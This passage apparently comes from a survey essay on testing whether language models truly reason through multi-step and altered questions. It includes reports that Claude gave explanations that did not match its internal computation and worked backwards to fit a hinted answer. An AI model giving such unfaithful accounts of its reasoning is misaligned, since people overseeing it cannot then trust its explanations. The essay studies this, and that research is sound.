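None of the models used extended reasoning, and the prompt asked for one definitive answer with a one-sentence explanation, so the results show what models do when they answer quickly. GPT-5.4 did so well on scrambled mathematics with its reasoning set to the highest level, so the two results don't conflict. With time to reason, it might also account for the cowboy leaving on a different day.

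### Taking away the right option

In *None of the Others*, Sánchez Salido, Gonzalo and Marco (2025) kept the wording of multiple-choice questions but replaced the correct option with "None of the other answers". For example, if a question asks for the capital of Australia and Canberra is replaced, a model can no longer pick the name it associates with the question and has to reject Sydney, Melbourne and Perth.

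One study tested 16 models on altered versions of questions from MMLU, a public set of exam questions in 57 subjects, and from a set of Spanish university entrance questions that had never been public. The models lost an average of 57% of their original accuracy on MMLU and 50% on the private questions, and losses for individual models ranged from 10% to 93%. On MMLU in English, o3-mini fell from 89% to 65%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 86% to 40%, and GPT-3.5 from 66% to 9%.

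The researchers attribute the losses largely to memorisation, but the models lost almost as much accuracy on the private questions, which they can't have memorised. Having seen the exact questions before can therefore explain only a small part of the losses. The models may still have relied on learned associations between a topic and its usual answer.

The altered questions are also harder, because on many exam questions it takes more knowledge to reject every wrong option than to recognise the right one. Someone who knows that Canberra is the capital can pick it without thinking about Perth. GPT-3.5's 9% is well below the roughly 25% that guessing would give, so it must have been avoiding the new option. Sánchez Salido and colleagues suggest that models learn in training that "none of the others" is rarely correct. Researchers could separate this habit from recall by replacing a wrong option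 with the same phrase and checking whether scores change.

Sánchez Salido and colleagues summarize the published version of this work in *On the Limits of LLM Reasoning* (2026). They report that models trained for reasoning lost much less accuracy than the others, and that a model's size was a poor predictor of its loss. The models date from early 2025 or before, so current ones may do better.

### Labelling correct answers as robust or spurious

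The tests above compare average scores, whereas the *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) examines whether a model that solves a particular hard mathematics problem would also solve altered versions of it. The organisers turned competition problems into templates, much as in GSM-Symbolic. In one template, the solver must find the length of a segment from the three sides of a triangle, and a short program computes the answer for any suitable sides. Štefánik and colleagues report that altered problems can still mislead leading models, including GPT-5.2.

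Ishraq, Nahid and colleagues (2026), in *Easy to Solve, Hard to Break?*, describe how the challenge labels each answer. It considers only problems that a model always solves in their original form. It then measures the model's accuracy under seven kinds of change and takes the largest drop:

largest drop = max(accuracy on the original − accuracy after each kind of change).

The answer counts as robust if the largest drop is at most 0.10 and spurious if it is at least 0.25. Cases in between get no label. For example, if a model solves the original every time, 95% of the reworded versions and 70% of the versions with an irrelevant detail, its largest drop is 0.30, so its original answer counts as spurious.

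The rule is strict because a large drop under any one of the seven kinds of change is enough to label an answer spurious. If each kind had a 10% chance of causing a large drop by accident, independently of the others, about 52% of good answers would be labelled spurious.

The label's meaning also depends on which change caused the drop. Six of the seven changes leave the correct answer unchanged. The seventh adds a premise that contradicts the rest of the problem, so the model should reply that there is no solution. On olympiad problems, this contradiction was the deciding change in 43% of cases, while surface changes such as rewording rarely mattered, but these figures come from only seven problems. On an easier set, one of the six answer-preserving changes decided most of the labels.

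A spurious label on an olympiad problem may therefore mean only that the model doesn't check whether the premises are consistent. Ishraq and colleagues tested this on 164 other competition problems with added contradictions. Skywork, a 7-billion-parameter model, never pointed out the contradiction in 274 attempts, and gave the original answer in 44% of them. It may have remembered that answer, or it may have ignored the new premise and solved the rest correctly. Another small model, Qwen3.5-4B, was somewhat less likely to notice a contradiction in problems that seemed familiar to it, as we would expect if it were recalling answers. However, problem length explained part of the difference.

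### Whether the model is correcting a mistake

Giving the old answer may be reasonable. Someone who asks how a cowboy could arrive on Sunday, stay one night and leave on Monday has probably misremembered the riddle, because nothing about that version is puzzling. Answering the usual version could then be more helpful than answering the question as written. Similarly, mentioning that five of Oliver's kiwis are small would be odd if their size didn't matter, so a reader might reasonably suppose that those five shouldn't be counted.

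Fascendini and colleagues consider a similar objection, that models rationally infer a trick because questions that look like riddles usually contain one. They reply that the models still aren't checking whether this particular question does. That is true of a model that never notices the change, but a model that notices it and decides it is a mistake has checked. Their results can't easily distinguish the two, since a model has to remember the original riddle in either case.

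The comparison with people is inconclusive because the researchers excluded answers from participants who already knew a riddle. The people who read the altered riddles literally therefore had no familiar version to confuse them with. A fairer comparison would use people who know the originals.

The objection is strongest when the edit is a single word and much weaker for riddles that the researchers changed more heavily. One original begins "I have cities, but no houses; forests, but no trees", and the answer is a map. The altered version lists cities, houses, forests, trees, water and fish, which nobody would produce by a typing error. The objection also doesn't apply to "none of the other answers", an ordinary exam option.

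Even when the old answer is a sensible guess, a model should flag it as a guess. Otherwise, a person who meant the new version gets a wrong answer without warning. The riddle test allowed models only one sentence of explanation. Researchers could instead prompt models to point out anything that looks like a mistake, or tell them that the wording is intentional. A model that was only correcting a supposed error should then answer the altered question correctly.

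### How far this applies to reading

Most of these tests use mathematics, riddles or multiple-choice questions without a passage, so the size of the losses doesn't apply to reading comprehension, where the passage supplies the facts and makes memory less necessary. Recall is still a risk, because HotpotQA, DROP and MuSiQue have been public for years and a language model may have seen their questions and answers. It could then answer even a four-step question correctly without using the passage.

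Recall could also explain part of the results for language models on contrast sets and rewritten questions, because a model may have seen the original questions but not the edited versions. The closest evidence comes from logic problems that Thatikonda and colleagues altered, which also supply their premises as text. The models repeated the original answers to those problems too rarely for recall to fully explain the results.

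Trouble with garbled text probably carries over more directly, because real documents contain typing and scanning errors. The excuse that a change looks like a mistake is weaker for passages, because a passage can repeat the changed detail or describe its consequences. A riddle may differ from the usual version by only one word, with nothing else to show what the writer meant. If three sentences in a passage depend on the cowboy leaving on Monday, a model that answers as though he left on Sunday has not followed the text. Counterfactual passages can provide this support when their writers change every related detail consistently.

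## Tests that examine the written reasoning and internal computation

In the tests described so far, researchers change a question or passage and infer from the model's answers how it reached them. Researchers can also look for the reasoning steps directly, in the chain of thought a model writes before its answer or in its internal computation.

### Correct answers with invalid reasoning

*Right Answer, Wrong Method* (Ren, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models reach correct answers to hard science problems through invalid reasoning. The study collected 3,528 solutions from eleven models to problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry. Some problems came from competitions and others from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions written by experts.

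They count a solution as invalid if an essential step uses a shortcut instead of the reasoning the problem is meant to test. For example, the model might recall a formula it was supposed to derive, or guess an answer and check only that it fits some of the conditions. Trying out values is acceptable if it is a normal method for the problem and the search covers every possibility.

Specialists with doctorates first labelled 300 solutions, one specialist per solution. Ren and colleagues used these labels to develop a panel of three models, which judged the full set by majority vote. They gave the panel the problem and the solution but not the reference answer. A model never judged its own solutions, so the other two had to agree before the panel could reject one of them.

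The table gives the results for seven of the eleven models.

| Model | Answered correctly | Share of correct answers judged invalid |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 48.1% | 21.0% |
| Kimi-K3 | 46.9% | 11.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.0% | 8.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 42.0% | 21.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 34.0% | 23.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 15.5% | 28.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 10.1% | 44.1% |

Invalid reasoning was much more common on hard problems. Counting wrong answers too, the panel rejected 2.2% of solutions on easy problems, 28.3% on competition problems and 37.4% on Humanity's Last Exam.

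The panel agreed with the specialists on 75.4% of the solutions they had labelled, but a panel that accepted every solution would have agreed on about 65%. It missed 39% of the solutions that specialists had called invalid and wrongly rejected 17% of the valid ones. Ren and colleagues treat their figures as lower bounds because the first error rate is higher than the second, but the figures are lower bounds only when invalid solutions are common. If 100 of 1,000 solutions were invalid, the panel would catch 61 of them at these error rates and wrongly reject about 150 valid ones, so its count would be twice the true number. It would overcount whenever fewer than about 30% of solutions were invalid, which may be true of most of these models. The panel's low rejection rate on easy problems suggests that it wrongly rejects fewer valid solutions there, so the size of the error is hard to estimate.

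Gemini's 8.2% also comes from a more lenient procedure than the one used for most models. Gemini was on the judging panel, so both of the other judges had to agree to reject its solutions.

The definition of an invalid solution can also be disputed. One problem gives a 32-digit number and asks which six consecutive primes multiply to it. A model estimated that the primes were near 200,162 and tested numbers around there until it found them. Ren and colleagues call this invalid because the model searched for the answer instead of deriving it as intended. But a whole number has only one prime factorisation, so finding six consecutive primes with the right product proves the answer. As with naming the only founder of Kaiser Ventures, the reasoning is sound but takes a different route.

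Ren and colleagues also told the three panel models to avoid shortcuts and to say so if they couldn't solve a problem rigorously. Under the strictest instructions, accuracy fell from 41.5% to 33.3%, and the models declined to answer 22.5% of the problems. The share of answers that were correct and validly derived fell less, from 34.7% to 31.3%. They conclude that most of the lost correct answers had depended on shortcuts. However, the instructions also made the models give up on some problems they could solve, especially in physics. On competition mathematics, one version of the instructions raised the share of validly derived correct answers from 51.9% to 56.2%, so the models had sometimes taken shortcuts on problems they could solve rigorously.

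### Why a sound explanation may not be the real one

The panel could judge only what the models wrote, and a model can write out valid steps without having used them to reach its answer. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) gives an example from Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the model adds 36 and 59 without writing out any steps, one part of its internal computation estimates the sum while another works out the last digit. When asked how it got 95, the model describes adding the columns and carrying the one, which is a correct method but not the one it used.

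Claude also sometimes worked backwards when the researchers gave it a hard problem and a hint about the answer, choosing intermediate steps that would lead to the hinted number. If those steps were valid, a reader who saw only the written solution would have had no reason to suspect this.

In *Opening the Black Box*, Pan, Liang and colleagues (2026) review many similar findings. For example, changing the order of the options in a multiple-choice question can change a model's answer, yet its written reasoning supports the new answer without mentioning the order. Models have also solved some complex problems after researchers replaced their written reasoning with rows of dots. The words contributed nothing in those cases, but writing the dots still gave the models more computation before the answer. Pan and colleagues explain such results by the fact that a model carries out many computations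 at once, while a written chain can describe at most one of the routes that contributed to the answer.

*Correct Prediction, Wrong Steps?* (Ling, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether four models' written reasoning improves when they are told the correct answer, as we might expect if models can fit steps to an answer they already have. On questions from DROP, automatic scores for the reasoning hardly changed. In a separate test, the models looked for mistakes in reasoning supplied to them, and knowing the answer made no significant difference in 11 of 12 comparisons. Ling and colleagues conclude that faulty steps don't come from uncertainty about the answer. But the automatic scores rate qualities such as grammar and how closely each step matches the problem, so they might not reflect improvements in the logic. The study also doesn't measure how often correct answers come with wrong steps.

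### Changing the written steps

A more direct test is to change a model's reasoning partway through and see whether the answer changes. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) did this with nine open-weight models, using 1,157 problems in mathematics, science and logic that all nine had solved. They cut each chain of thought at one of five points, from 10% to 90% of the way through, made a change, and let the model continue from there eight times.

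The researchers changed the reasoning in seven ways. Some changes were harmless, such as paraphrasing the reasoning so far. Others added random characters or a paragraph from Wikipedia, and the most hostile inserted a wrong step or a false fact. In one problem, putting a 5 in front of a two-digit number gives a number that is 12 less than nine times the original. (The answer is 64, because nine times 64 is 576, and 564 is 12 less than that.) The researchers inserted the false claim that nine times any two-digit number is always 10 less than the number with the 5 in front.

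The models usually recovered, giving the correct answer in most of their eight attempts. Larger models recovered more often, and early changes did more damage than late ones. After irrelevant or misleading text, the reasoning sometimes more than tripled in length, and the models often wrote phrases like "wait" or "let me check". This suggests that they noticed something was wrong and worked around it. For instance, the false claim about multiplying by nine contradicts the problem, so a model that tried to use it would soon run into a contradiction.

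Paraphrasing removed many of the expressions of doubt from the models' earlier reasoning, and accuracy fell more than the change in meaning would suggest. The models were therefore sensitive to the style of that reasoning as well as its content.

Recovery is hard to interpret as evidence of whether a model reasons in steps. A model may reach the right answer after a wrong step because it checks its work, or because the written steps had little influence on the answer. Longer reasoning after the wrong step suggests checking, but it doesn't always rule out the second explanation.

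### Training models to follow their steps

Nadgir, Balasubramanian and Chaudhari (2026), in *The Dichotomy Between Pattern Recognition and Step-by-Step Reasoning*, separated these explanations by controlling what a model learned. They trained copies of a small Qwen model (1.5 billion parameters) to solve equations such as −4(2x + 13) + 10 = −122. One copy learned to write each operation and the resulting equation, such as "subtract 10 from both sides" followed by −4(2x + 13) = −132. Another learned to write only the operations, and a third learned to give the answer immediately.

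The copy that wrote out every equation solved 97.3% of the test problems. The copy that wrote only operations solved 58.7%, barely more than the 56.4% solved by the copy that wrote no reasoning. Incorrect steps accompanied 16.6% of the operations-only copy's correct answers, but none of the correct answers from the copy that wrote out every equation.

The researchers then replaced some of the operations with random ones as the models were writing. A model can still reach the same solution if it accounts for the change, for instance by subtracting 5 after a random operation adds 5 to both sides. With these replacements, up to 35% of the correct answers from the operations-only copy came with incorrect steps, compared with at most 3% for the copy that wrote every equation.

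But the operations-only copy was more likely to get the right answer after a disruption. When each operation had a 30% chance of being replaced, it gave 428 correct answers and the other copy gave 190. The copy that followed its written equations carried its mistakes forward. When the researchers inserted an equation from a different problem, it tended to solve that problem instead. Here, resistance to disruption was a sign that the answer depended less on the written steps, so the recovery that von Recum and colleagues observed is not necessarily proof of careful reasoning. All but one of their models were larger, however, and all had been trained to write long chains of thought, so the same explanation may not apply.

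Nadgir and colleagues explain the advantage of writing out each equation by how much a model has to learn. Suppose a task has 20 stages, with two possible situations at each stage, and either situation can lead to either one at the next. There are more than a million possible chains but only 76 different steps between neighbouring stages. If the current situation is always written down, a model can learn the steps separately and combine them in new ways. The researchers prove that, when the training chains are drawn at random,

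expected number of training chains needed ≤ number of different steps / ε,

where ε is the share of all possible chains that may still contain a step the model has never seen. To cover 95% of the chains in this example, ε is 0.05 and at most 1,520 training chains are needed on average. If the current situation isn't written down, the next step depends on the whole history. The model then sees too few examples of each history and falls back on patterns across the entire text.

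The same thing happened on a reading task. In one story, Nicholas puts a harmonica in a canvas bag and leaves the room, then Julia moves it to a leather pouch. The question is where Nicholas will look for it. The answer is the canvas bag, because he didn't see Julia move it. The test stories were longer, with 20 actions and several objects. A copy of the model that recorded what everyone believed after each action scored 86.6%. One that restated each line and described only what had just changed scored 43.8%, although its reasoning was nearly as long. Picking out only the few relevant sentences gave 69.4%. So length alone didn't help, and neither did repeating the text.

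These results come from a small model trained on one narrow task at a time. To test whether larger models also rely on their recent steps, the researchers gave Qwen3 models with 14 and 32 billion parameters access to only the question and the latest part of their own reasoning. With about a tenth of the usual length visible, both kept roughly 90% of their accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, and 80% on a harder mathematics test. When the 14-billion-parameter model had access to a random selection of its earlier words instead, its accuracy on both tests fell almost to zero. On these problems, the models clearly used their recent written steps to reach their answers, even if those steps didn't describe all of their internal computation.

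### Combining recalled facts without writing

A model that answers immediately produces no written steps to inspect. To test whether it can still combine facts, researchers ask it to complete a sentence, such as one about which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. The bridge entity is 1984, and the answer is the United States. But Johansson is American, and her name appears alongside "United States" in many documents, so a model could give the right answer from that association without working out the year. It could also guess, since the United States is a common answer to questions about countries.

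Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, built a dataset called SOCRATES to prevent this. They generated about 100,000 two-step queries from a database of facts, avoiding coincidences like the one about Johansson. They then searched about 4.8 billion documents from six public training collections and dropped every query whose starting name and answer occurred in the same document, which left 7,232 queries. Companies don't publish most of their training data, so they couldn't be sure that a given model had never seen the two names together. They therefore also searched the web with Google, and found that the strong results for some kinds of query remained.

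They also removed the name from each query and asked about "the year the person was born". If a model answered both this version and the full query correctly, they excluded the query for that model. This rule removes only correct answers, some of which may have come from real reasoning, so it can only lower a model's score.

For the remaining queries, the researchers calculated what they call latent composability, which is one minus the compositionality gap. A high score means that a model usually combines the facts it can recall. Models had to answer directly, and the researchers discarded any response that included the bridge entity before the answer.

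| Queries | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| All | 8.4% | 7.6% |
| Bridge entity is a country | 82.6% | 84.5% |
| Bridge entity is a year | 6.7% | 5.7% |

In a query for the national anthem of the country where a certain university is located, the bridge entity is the country. In a query for the winner of the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year a certain person was born, it is the year. More than 96% of the queries have a year as the bridge entity, so the overall scores are weak evidence about the other kinds. The high scores for countries come from at most 166 queries.

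With a chain of thought, GPT-4o combined the facts correctly 92.8% of the time, and the type of bridge entity made much less difference. Increasing model size also helped far more with written reasoning than with direct answers. On Omanic, too, writing out the steps helped models combine facts they already knew.

Yang, Kassner and colleagues suggest that models do well with countries because facts about countries often appear together in their training data. The models in the study date from 2024, so newer ones may do better with years.

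To find out how much the precautions mattered, the researchers built a second dataset with the same mixture of queries but without the filters. Scores on it were about three times as high. Some of that difference may be due to shortcuts, and some to the filters, which favour less famous names. The researchers also checked the questions that Press and colleagues used to study the compositionality gap. For 85% of them, the starting name and the answer appeared together in at least one document in a large public collection. A model could therefore have answered many of those questions through a direct association, though the shared documents don't show that it did.

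The firmest evidence comes from OLMo, a small model whose entire training data is public. At some point in training, it correctly answered 13 queries whose starting name and answer it had never seen in the same training sequence. In 12 of the 13, it learned the two separate facts before it could answer the combined query. Such successes were rare, since it knew both facts at some point for 110 queries.

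### Replacing the intermediate result

These scores show that models sometimes combine facts internally, but not how they do it. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) looked for the intermediate step inside Claude 3.5 Haiku. They asked it to complete "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it correctly answered "Austin". The intended intermediate step is to identify the state as Texas.

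A language model's internal activity consists of huge numbers of values that are hard to interpret individually, so the researchers trained a second model to reproduce much of this activity using "features", patterns that often correspond to a recognisable idea, such as Texas or capital cities. They then traced which features influenced which others. The features for Dallas activated those for Texas, which combined with the features for capitals to produce "Austin".

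This was only a hypothesis about Claude, because the second model is an imperfect copy. The researchers tested it by changing Claude's own internal activity. When they suppressed the features for Dallas, those for Texas weakened and Claude named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features for saying a capital, it no longer named one.

In the most informative test, the researchers replaced the bridge entity. They identified the features for California using a similar prompt about Oakland. Then, on the question about Dallas, they suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones. Claude answered "Sacramento". If it had only memorised that Dallas goes with Austin, changing the state should not have made it answer with California's capital. The test is similar to rewriting a passage so that the first step has a different result, except that the researchers changed the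 result inside the model and left the question unchanged.

Lindsey and colleagues also found a shortcut from the question to "Austin" operating alongside the two-step route through Texas. The swap shows that the state can determine the answer, but not how much each route contributed to Claude's original answer.

Dallas and Austin occur together in many documents, so the filter used for SOCRATES would have removed this question, but Claude still took both steps. A model can reason in steps even when frequent association makes a shortcut possible, so excluding every such question may hide some real reasoning.

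This is one example, chosen because the method worked on it. Lindsey and colleagues say their tracing method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they have tried. They also had to apply stronger changes when they replaced Texas with places that aren't American states.

### Whether the steps happen in order

A language model processes text through a series of layers, each working on the output of the one before. The Dallas experiment fits a simple picture in which earlier layers find the bridge entity and later ones use it to find the answer. Pan and colleagues describe several studies that support this picture. They also describe a common failure in which a model finds the bridge entity too late for the remaining layers to use it. Some of these errors disappeared when researchers copied the late result back into an earlier layer and let the model continue from there.

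*Layer-Order Inversion* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) disputes this account for longer questions. The researchers tested GPT-J (6 billion parameters) and Llama 3 (8 billion) on questions with two to four steps. To find out what a layer contained, they copied its values into a separate prompt designed to elicit a description, then checked which name the model produced. They did this at two places in each question, the name it starts from and its last word.

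On two-step questions, the bridge entity appeared before the final answer, as expected. In Llama, the bridge entity first appeared at the starting name, at layer 4.6 on average, and the final answer appeared at the last word, at layer 10.1. On four-step questions, the final answer first appeared at layer 4.2, before even the first bridge entity, at layer 5.6. This order would be impossible if the model had to finish each step before beginning the next.

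GPT-J's results are less clear. On four-step questions, the final answer appeared at layer 9.5 on average, well after the first bridge entity, which appeared at the starting name at layer 5.4. The answer appeared before the bridge entities only when the researchers looked for all the bridge entities at the last word.

Liu and colleagues propose that early layers recall many related facts at once, including possible final answers, and that later layers select among them. But a name can be present in a layer without affecting the model's answer, so the researchers disrupted the early layers at different places in the question. In GPT-J, disrupting them near the last word had a large effect on the answer. In Llama, this had much less effect than disrupting them at the starting name. The final answer appeared early most clearly in Llama, but its early appearance seems to have had little influence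 there.

The models could also have answered some questions through direct associations, because Liu and colleagues didn't exclude names that occur together in training data. An early answer could come from such an association while the steps continue separately, as they did for Dallas and Austin. The results are therefore good evidence that the models don't rely only on a strict sequence of steps, but they don't show that the models skip the steps.

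### Recalled facts and facts in a passage

The mixture of routes inside a model helps explain why answer-based tests often gave mixed results. If a model has both a two-step route and a shortcut, removing one fact may leave its answer unchanged even though the model normally uses that fact. Pan and colleagues also describe work in which models guessed based on surface plausibility when the text contained distractors, but looked up each intermediate result in turn after further training. This fits the results of the distractor tests, in which some models matched words and others followed a connected path.

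The two kinds of evidence support different interpretations of a stable answer. In tests that reword a question or add false paragraphs, an unchanged correct answer counts as a success. In the equation experiment, however, the model that used its steps less gave the more stable answers.

The internal experiments on Dallas, SOCRATES and four-step questions all tested facts that models had learned in training. To recall both facts, a model must find the bridge entity early enough to retrieve the second fact in its remaining layers, whereas a model reading a passage that contains both can take the second fact from the text, which may be easier. On CofCA's invented passages, GPT-4 usually answered the whole question correctly when it got both steps right. This result isn't directly comparable with GPT-4o's low score on years, but it shows that a low score on recalled facts doesn't imply equally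 poor reading.

A passage also provides shortcuts that recall doesn't, such as matching words or picking the only name of the right type. Claude's two steps from Dallas to Austin are therefore weak evidence that it would take both steps in the bonobo question. A closer test would add a second animal with a former name to the ten paragraphs, then replace the model's internal representation of the bonobo with that of the second animal. If the model finds the name by first identifying the animal that the reserve protects, its answer should change to the second animal's former name.

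## What inconsistent answers show about understanding

Many researchers take failures on these tests as evidence that models don't understand what they read. The argument runs as follows:

1. A reader who understands the steps behind a question can handle small changes to them.
2. The model gives wrong answers after such changes.
3. So the model does not understand the steps.

For example, if a model gives the same answer when asked which of two genera has more plant species and which has fewer, it apparently never compared the two numbers.

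The conclusion would follow if both premises always held, but neither does. Readers who understand a question sometimes get an altered version wrong, and a wrong answer can have causes other than the altered step. How much a failure shows depends on how often readers who understand would also fail. Suppose they fail one altered question in ten, while readers who don't understand fail six in ten. A reader who doesn't understand is then six times as likely to fail, so a failure is fairly strong evidence of not understanding. If readers who understand fail five in ten, those who don't are only 1.2 times as likely to fail, and a failure shows almost nothing.

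### How people read

People also make mistakes that seem to come from shortcuts. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, most people answer "two", even if they know that the ark was Noah's. Psychologists call this the Moses illusion. In the original experiment, published in 1981, people answered 52.3% of the questions with a wrong name as if the name were right, although they knew the right name and the researchers had warned them that some questions might be faulty.

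People who answer a faulty question might have noticed the mistake and politely ignored it. Speckmann and Unkelbach (2020), in *Moses, money, and multiple-choice*, tested this by offering "can't say" as an option for every question. Their 98 students still gave the Moses-type answer to 49% of the faulty questions. Some may not have known the facts, since other students from the same university could supply the right name for only about 70% of the questions. But even if the students gave a Moses-type answer every time they didn't know the right name, they would still have missed the wrong name in about a quarter of the cases where they knew the right one. In later experiments, paying people for correct answers reduced the illusion only slightly.

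The leading explanation is that people check only whether a question roughly matches what they remember. Moses and Noah are both biblical figures, so the match is good enough. When researchers replaced Moses with Nixon, the illusion disappeared.

Something similar may happen with grammar. People who read "While Ana dressed the baby played in the crib" often come away believing that Ana dressed the baby. Such errors led to a theory that people normally analyse a sentence only as far as the task requires. *Good enough processing* (Frances, 2024) reviewed 21 studies that tested this theory directly on healthy adults and found mixed evidence. In one study, people read "The maid of the princess who scratched herself in public" faster than versions in which only the maid or only the princess could have done the scratching, as if they hadn't tried to decide who it was. But a later analysis of the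 same data concluded that readers rarely leave such sentences undecided.

So the first premise is false of people in some conditions, and a model that misses a false assumption in a question may only be making the same mistake people make. People are much more consistent on ordinary questions about a text. For *To Test Machine Comprehension, Start by Defining Comprehension*, Dunietz, Burnham and colleagues (2020) wrote 201 questions about two short stories, mostly in pairs that asked for the same information in different ways. Two people averaged 96% on single questions and 93% on complete groups. Failure on questions like these is better evidence against a model than failure on trick questions that people also get wrong.

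Researchers don't always check which kind of question they have. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* uses the word "anthropofabulation" for the habit of scoring machines against an inflated idea of what people can do. Few tests in this field have people answer both the original and the altered questions.

### Ability and performance

The second premise is that the model failed because the steps changed. But cognitive scientists distinguish competence, an underlying ability, from performance, what someone does on a particular occasion. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) describes a student who knows the material but fails a test because of anxiety, and another who passes by cheating without knowing it. In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, Firestone (2020) applies the distinction to machines, whose strange mistakes may come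 from a deep difference in ability or only from something superficial.

*Anthropocentric bias* adds that researchers who apply the distinction to language models usually warn that a model may score well without having the ability being tested, but rarely consider that it may have the ability and still score badly. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) lists things that can lower a capable model's score, including the prompt's format and length and restrictions on the answer. A model that can't produce an answer in the required format may still assign the right answer a higher probability than the wrong one. Comparisons with people can also be unfair, because human participants often get instructions and practice questions that the model doesn't.

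Geva and colleagues' READER model probably failed some yes/no questions because it didn't answer yes or no at all. Those failures are little evidence of whether it can compare two numbers.

A defender of a model could excuse any failure this way, so the excuse needs testing. If a particular obstacle caused the failure, removing it should raise the score. Zhang and colleagues tested this by telling models where the evidence was. Scores rose, but many errors remained that trouble finding the evidence can't explain.

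The case is less clear for models that combine facts well only when they write out their reasoning. Forbidding written steps could hide an ability the model has, just as taking away paper could hide a person's ability to do long division. The writing could also supply something the model otherwise lacks. Either way, failing without written steps doesn't show that the model would fail in normal use, where it can write as much as it needs.

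### Whether a few examples repair the failure

Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019), in *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, proposed a way to find out why a model fails an altered test. They train an already trained model a little more on a small number of altered examples, then measure its scores on new questions from both the original and altered tests. They describe three outcomes.

| After the extra training | What Liu and colleagues infer |
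|---|---|
| The model does well on both tests | The original training data lacked variety |
| Neither score changes | This kind of model has a real weakness |
| The score on the original test falls | The two sets of questions conflict in some way, for example because one has cues that the other lacks |

Most of the experiments used natural language inference, in which a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Adding the empty phrase "and true is true" to the second sentence lowered the scores of two models. After training on only 100 such examples, one of them regained more than 90% of the drop in its score and still did well on the original test. But extra training barely helped either model with spelling errors, even when the researchers gave one of them access to the individual letters of each word.

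One model had lost accuracy on questions about quantities, such as whether 350 pounds of cement is less than 750. After training on 100 examples, it regained all of that accuracy but got worse at the original test. It is unlikely to have learned arithmetic from so few examples. Liu and colleagues found that three simple rules were enough to answer more than 80% of the quantity questions. For instance, 35% of the questions had "more than" or "less than" in the second sentence, and the answer to 95% of those was "neutral".

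They found the same outcome on a reading test made of SQuAD passages to which Jia and Liang (2017) had added a misleading final sentence. One passage says that John Elway played in Super Bowl XXXIII at age 38, and the added sentence gives another quarterback's jersey number in "Champ Bowl XXXIV". After training on 400 of these passages, the BiDAF model regained more than 60% of the score it had lost on them, but its score on ordinary SQuAD questions fell. It had probably learned to ignore the last sentence.

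A quick repair can therefore mean that the model already had the ability and only needed training on the new form of question, or that it learned a new shortcut. Testing the repaired model on altered questions from a different source can distinguish the two. Geva and colleagues' retrained models did much better on questions generated by the researchers' own program but no better on handwritten ones. *Is My Model Using The Right Evidence?* (2021), which applied the method to questions about tables, also found that extra training raised scores on the altered examples but lowered them on the original tests.

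If further training cleanly fixes a model's inconsistent answers, then this kind of model can learn to handle the change, so the gap was in its training data. But the original model was still not taking the steps reliably, and it is the one people would have used. Whether the gap was in the data or in the ability matters for how to fix a model, but much less for whether to trust it as it is.

### Old failures and high scores

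A failure is also evidence only against the models that failed. In *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, Bowman (2021) objects that researchers often cite the failures of old models as if they applied to current ones. Bowman's main example is Jia and Liang's test. The table gives F1 scores on ordinary SQuAD questions and on two versions with misleading sentences.

| Model | SQuAD | First altered version | Second altered version |
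|---|---|---|---|
| ReasoNet (2017) | 81 | 39 | 50 |
| BERT-Base (2018) | 87 | 64 | 72 |
| XLNet-Base (2019) | 89 | 69 | 77 |

Error rates had halved in two years, yet papers from 2020 still cited the 2017 result as a fact about current systems. The delay between a model's release and published analysis of it makes this worse. Bowman looked at ten papers on the weaknesses of language models from a 2021 conference, and none studied a model released after the summer of 2019. A reader of that literature would compare the successes of new models with the failures of old ones.

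Bowman also objects to test sets that contain only questions a particular model got wrong. That model must score zero on them however good it is, and similar models will also do badly, so a low score shows little about ability. The objection applies to part of the literature on multi-step questions, because DROP's question writers could submit only questions that BiDAF had missed.

Bowman also argues that underclaiming does practical harm. A company that sees a system working well has little reason to listen to researchers who say it understands nothing, and may ignore their warnings about real dangers, such as bias. Bowman objects to hype too, and criticises a well-known paper that claimed machine translation had reached human level.

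The opposite mistake is to read too much into high scores. Mitchell and Krakauer (2022), in *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models*, point out that names such as "reading comprehension" imply that a task requires humanlike understanding, which may be false. They also describe the Eliza effect, people's tendency to see understanding in any machine that shows even a hint of humanlike language. HotpotQA's "multi-hop" label was similarly misleading, because a model could do well by reading one paragraph at a time.

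Bowman's warning is about which model a result describes, while Mitchell and Krakauer's is about what the result measures, so the two are compatible. A claim about current models needs a recent test that also rules out the known shortcuts.

### Saying first what comprehension requires

Few test builders say what a reader should have understood. Dunietz and colleagues compare the usual way of building tests to training as a sprinter by picking whichever exercises in the gym look hard. They accept that multi-hop questions cause many errors, but argue that what matters for an application is which facts the system can extract, whether that takes "zero inference steps or seven".

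One proposal is to base comprehension tests on the content of a text. For stories, it draws on psychological research to list four things a reader should know: where everything is, the order of events, what causes them, and why the characters act as they do. In one example, a dog called Rover runs out of the door, barks when he feels the rain and runs back in. A reader should be able to say that Rover is inside at the end and that he went in because he would rather not get wet. Test writers rarely ask such questions because the answers seem too obvious.

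XLNet answered 37% of Dunietz and colleagues' questions about the two stories correctly, but got every question right in only 20% of the groups. They take this 17-point drop as a sign that many of its correct answers were lucky or came from unreliable cues. But a model with 37% accuracy and independent errors would get both questions in a pair right only about 14% of the time, so XLNet was more consistent than independent errors would predict. The low accuracy is stronger evidence than the drop, but it comes from a single 2019 model, so Bowman's warning applies here too.

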